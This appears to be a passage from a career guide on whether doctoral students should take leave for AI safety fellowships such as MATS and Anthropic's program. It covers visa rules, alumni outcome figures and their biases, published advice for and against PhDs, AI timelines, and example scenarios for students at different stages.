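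A student from outside the European Union who is doing a PhD in an EU country also has to avoid losing their residence permit there. A German permit, for example, normally lapses after six months abroad unless the authorities agree to a longer absence. Twelve weeks in Berkeley would be safe, but staying there for a six-month extension would not. The student could ask to do the extension remotely from Germany if the German permit allows the work.

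**A Student visa holder in Britain with a place in London** usually can't take part full-time in either program during the doctorate, because neither sponsors a visa and the student can't work 40 hours a week. MATS's rare 20-hour arrangement might be possible, since MATS allows part-time participation from Britain. It would use the student's whole weekly work allowance, so the student would have to give up any paid teaching. The university's visa team would also need to approve the form of the contract.

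Waiting until after the degree is more realistic. Britain's Graduate visa lets people who completed a doctorate there work for three years without a sponsor, which would satisfy Anthropic's requirement and allow a full-time place at MATS in London. A student within a year of finishing would probably do better to finish the thesis and apply for a cohort that starts afterwards.

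## What participants did next, and when a leave is worth it

Most people who complete these programs go on to work in AI safety, and more than a third of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company. These figures cover all fellows, and there seem to be no published results for doctoral students on leave, who, unlike other fellows, have an unfinished thesis to return to.

### Results for all fellows

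Most of the figures below come from the programs. The exception is Christopher Clay's count in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which is based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 218 from MATS.

| Source | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announcement for the January 2027 cohort | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 65% published work from the fellowship; over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time |
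| Anthropic, posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Earlier cohorts, number not given | Over 80% produced papers; over 40% received a full-time offer |
| MATS, notice to summer 2026 applicants | Alumni, from 446 fellows in all | About 80% work in AI safety or security; around 10% co-founded a startup in the field |
| Clay | 647 LinkedIn profiles | About 80% work in AI safety; 11% did another fellowship afterwards |
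| MATS, 2024 alumni survey | 72 replies, a 46% response rate | 78% work on making AI safe, including 29% who do so independently |
| MATS, follow-up of the spring 2024 extension | 18 replies from 36 fellows | 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had no job about five months later |

Anthropic's two sets of figures measure different things, so the apparent decline between them may not be real. A fellow who turns down an offer and goes back to finish a thesis counts toward the 40% with offers but not the 35% who joined. A fellow can also produce a paper without having published it yet, and people in the latest cohorts have had little time to publish.

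An outside summary, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, gives a third version, in which over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time. Anthropic planned that cohort for 10 to 15 people, so the figure would mean about five to seven hires, and one person deciding differently would have changed the percentage by 7 to 10 points. The current 35% is the better guide because it covers many more people.

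The MATS extension follow-up also covered very few people. Four were pursuing a PhD and three had no job. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models), but MATS found no clear case of one who succeeded. Two fellows whose first choice was to start or continue a PhD did so.

These results are probably too pessimistic for a fellow today. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution interview recorded before the summer 2026 cohort, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year.

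### How much the programs contributed

People who answer alumni surveys may be doing better than those who don't. MATS's 2024 survey had a 46% response rate, so it went to about 157 people, 56 of whom said they worked on AI safety. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply worked on AI safety, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably much closer to 90%, since Clay also found about 80% without relying on survey replies. But Clay judged by eye who worked in AI safety, and people who have left the field may be less likely to list a fellowship on LinkedIn. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and warns that the 123 replies skew heavily toward engaged and successful alumni.

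Selection is a bigger problem, because people who get offers from competitive programs would often have found good jobs anyway. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to MATS (2026). Kidd says fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average, so doctoral students may do better than other fellows even if the program adds no more to their careers than to anyone else's.

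A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS put about 63 people on its summer 2026 waitlist, and those who never got in would make a good comparison group because luck plays a large part near the cutoff. In three earlier cohorts, application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the program also records which applicants are enrolled students, so it could run the same comparison for students alone.

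Most alumni think the program helped. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is harder to interpret for doctoral students, who would probably have published something else if they had stayed in their lab.

The programs also define success differently from how a student might. MATS's 80% includes someone who quits a PhD to join a safety team, but not someone who returns to a chemistry PhD, finishes it and becomes a chemist, even if the fellowship helped them decide.

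### Doctoral students who took part

The most useful accounts are three anonymous comments in MATS's 2024 survey. They don't give the formal terms on which each student left.

One alumnus had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and hoped to build a thesis project on an idea from the fellowship. Most students on leave would want this result, because the months away also advance the thesis. The student was still working on the idea at the time of the survey, which doesn't record whether it worked or whether the supervisor accepted it.

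Another, asked about negative effects, said that MATS had "slightly impacted my relationship with my PhD supervisor" because the work was completely unrelated to the doctorate. The complaint is mild, but a strained relationship with a supervisor can matter for years.

The third was about to join Anthropic and planned to pause the PhD "for the foreseeable future" to do useful safety research, gain experience at a frontier lab and save money. An advisor who worries that a student won't come back has cases like this in mind.

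A student can finish a PhD after a long pause. Trenton Bricken paused a Harvard PhD indefinitely while working at Anthropic and has since earned the degree, according to the MATS mentor profile *Trenton Bricken*. Bricken paused for a job rather than a fellowship, though, and one case doesn't show how often people return.

Advisors can also be enthusiastic. When Bilgehan Sel, a computer engineering student, joined the 32-person second cohort of Anthropic's fellowship, Sel's advisor Ming Jin called it "a significant, well-deserved honor" in Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025). Jin and Sel were already discussing AI safety together, which probably made the fellowship much easier to support.

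### Advice about PhDs, applied to leave

Advice from MATS or Anthropic staff about taking leave is hard to find. The closest is Kidd's remark that a strong option for many people is to "stay in academia, get your bachelor's, get your PhD". Kidd was explaining why people with little research experience struggle to get hired, so the remark supports finishing a PhD at some point but has little bearing on a four-month break. Most other published advice is about whether to start or quit a PhD.

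*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, is the best-known argument for doing a PhD in the field. It mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Gleave recommends a PhD to people who want to become research leads, the people who come up with research ideas, choose between them and decide what to do with the results. Testing an idea can take six months, but a good advisor can often say within a week whether it is promising, so a student learns from many more ideas than they could test alone. Engineers at a company mostly carry out other people's ideas, and independent researchers usually lack a mentor.

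One reader of Gleave and colleagues replied that research leads have few attractive jobs available, because funders tend to favor particular topics and academic posts pay badly and involve a lot of teaching. Kidd describes a more encouraging job market, in which growing organizations have the money to hire but struggle to find people who can soon lead research and manage others. Both may be right, because the reader wanted freedom to pursue an independent agenda, whereas an organization may want someone to lead work it has already chosen.

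Gleave's argument doesn't count against a short leave, since a student who comes back still gets nearly all of the training. Gleave also writes that a PhD teaches people to get research ideas to work but does little to teach them to judge whether the results matter for safety, and suggests an internship with a safety team as one remedy.

The opposite case comes from a former doctoral student in Germany who worked on technical AI safety and quit. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that most academic papers have no practical effect, that students don't hear which problems are urgent inside AI companies, and that they lack the computing power for some of the most important work. It also says a PhD commits people for three to seven years and that many more students should quit.

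A reader objected that a PhD is the easiest research funding to get for someone without one, and that students can attend fellowships during the degree. Taking leave is one way to do that, and lets a student, without giving up the degree, get a few months of the contact and computing that the author missed.

The author thinks a fellowship is better done before a PhD than during or after it, because the experience can help someone decide whether to start one. By the same reasoning, a fellowship is most informative for an enrolled student who has most of the doctorate ahead and could still change topic, change advisor or leave.

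Students who are thinking of quitting also need a specific alternative to compare with staying, because leaving could mean anything from a job at Anthropic to a year of unpaid reading. Some people benefit from leaving before they know what they want, but a fellowship is a less risky way to find out. It pays a salary and has an end date, and a student who takes a leave can return to the PhD.

### What matters most in the decision

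A fellowship close to the thesis is easier to arrange and may produce a chapter, but a student who already works on AI safety with a good advisor has less to gain from one. The gain is largest for a student who wants to move into the field and can't do so from their current group, though that student is also the most likely to annoy their advisor.

The mentor matters more than the name of the program. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. The less useful mentors were generally short of time or had less mentoring experience. Before accepting, a student can ask how often the mentor will meet them, and ask former fellows whether the promised meetings took place.

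Fellows don't necessarily get much more time with a mentor than they would with an advisor. MATS promises at least an hour a week. In a survey by Nature Portfolio (2025), nearly half of US doctoral students reported less than an hour a week with their advisor, so about half already get that much. For those students, the benefit would have to come from the mentor's knowledge of AI safety and from a reference that employers in the field trust.

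*The serious people are in War Mode* is an account by someone who attended MATS from January to March 2026. The writer, who had no first-author papers at top conferences and no formal research experience, considers a mentor's reference more valuable than anything a fellow could gain by applying for jobs during the main program. They question why anyone would do MATS if such a reference wouldn't improve their CV much. A doctoral student with several good papers and a well-known advisor has reason to consider that question before giving up a semester.

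The same account suggests that fellows would have little time to work on a thesis in the evenings. Most seemed to work 10 to 12 hours a day during the week and several more at weekends, well above the 40 hours in the program's terms. The author also advises fellows to wait until the extension to look for jobs, so a student who has to be back on campus after 12 weeks may return before starting to look.

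The right to return matters most to students who are unsure about leaving academia, because a guaranteed place with funding makes it safe for them to try a new field. Students who have already decided to quit lose little if their department won't readmit them.

### Does fast AI progress make waiting too costly?

Some people argue that AI is advancing so quickly that safety research has to happen now. Gleave partly agrees. Becoming a research lead takes about five years, so that path looks poor to anyone who expects AI to transform the world sooner than that. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues in reply that forecasts of advanced AI are too unreliable to plan around a particular date. Kidd's forecast in the interview shows how wide the range is, with a central estimate of 2033 for human-level AI but a 20% chance of it by 2028. Those numbers are about a year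 old, so a student should look for newer ones.

A student can estimate the risk of waiting without knowing exactly when AI progress will make it too late for their safety work to matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this happening each year. The risk of being too late is then 11% after a six-month wait and 59% after a four-year wait. With a yearly chance of 5%, the risks are about 3% and 19%. The argument against waiting is therefore much stronger for a student early in the doctorate than for one who has nearly finished. It is weak for anyone whose thesis is already useful safety research, because that student has already started the work.

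### A second-year student with an unrelated thesis

A fluid dynamics student who has four years left and wants to know whether to move into AI safety has a good reason to try a fellowship soon. A four-month fellowship is about 8% of the time remaining, and what they learn could change how they spend the rest.

The MATS summer cohort is the best first choice, because a student at a university on semesters can attend without taking leave. If the student doesn't enjoy the work, they have lost one summer and can go back to fluid dynamics with no further doubts. If they do enjoy it, they can apply for jobs, ask for the extension or look for an advisor who would supervise a safety thesis.

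A semester at Anthropic is also reasonable if the department has agreed to take the student back and someone has agreed to fund them. Without both, the student would risk a funded PhD for a fellowship that may not lead to a job, and would do better to wait for a summer place. Passing any qualifying exam before leaving also makes sense, since it will be harder after several months of thinking about something else.

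An international student in the US would have a harder time, because it is difficult to show that AI safety work relates to a major in fluid dynamics. They might do better to change topic first and then apply for a fellowship.

### A student six months from finishing

Suppose a student expects to submit in early June 2027 and has an offer from Anthropic for January. After a four-month leave, they would return in May with nearly all of the remaining work still to do, and would submit in October at the earliest. They might not be allowed to write during the leave, even if they had the energy. For example, the University of St Andrews lists internships among the reasons for leave in its *Leave of Absence (Postgraduate Research Students)*, but tells students not to work on the thesis while they are away.

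This student should usually finish first. They can ask Anthropic for a later start and also apply to the MATS summer cohort, which begins on June 1. If the thesis runs a week or two late, they can ask MATS to let them arrive later. The delay is only about five months, and afterwards they can accept an extension or a job without negotiating with the university. Having the degree won't count against them, since Kidd says about 15% of MATS fellows already have a PhD.

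There are exceptions. A student whose funding has run out may need the fellowship stipend to finish the PhD. Another may have to wait months for data or equipment and could spend that time on a fellowship. A place with a particular mentor may also be worth a delay if that mentor doesn't expect to take fellows again.

The student should also decide beforehand what they would do if the fellowship led to a job. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company, so this could well happen. A thesis that needs six more months of work is hard to finish alongside a demanding job, and the best time to ask for a start date after thesis submission is before signing the contract.
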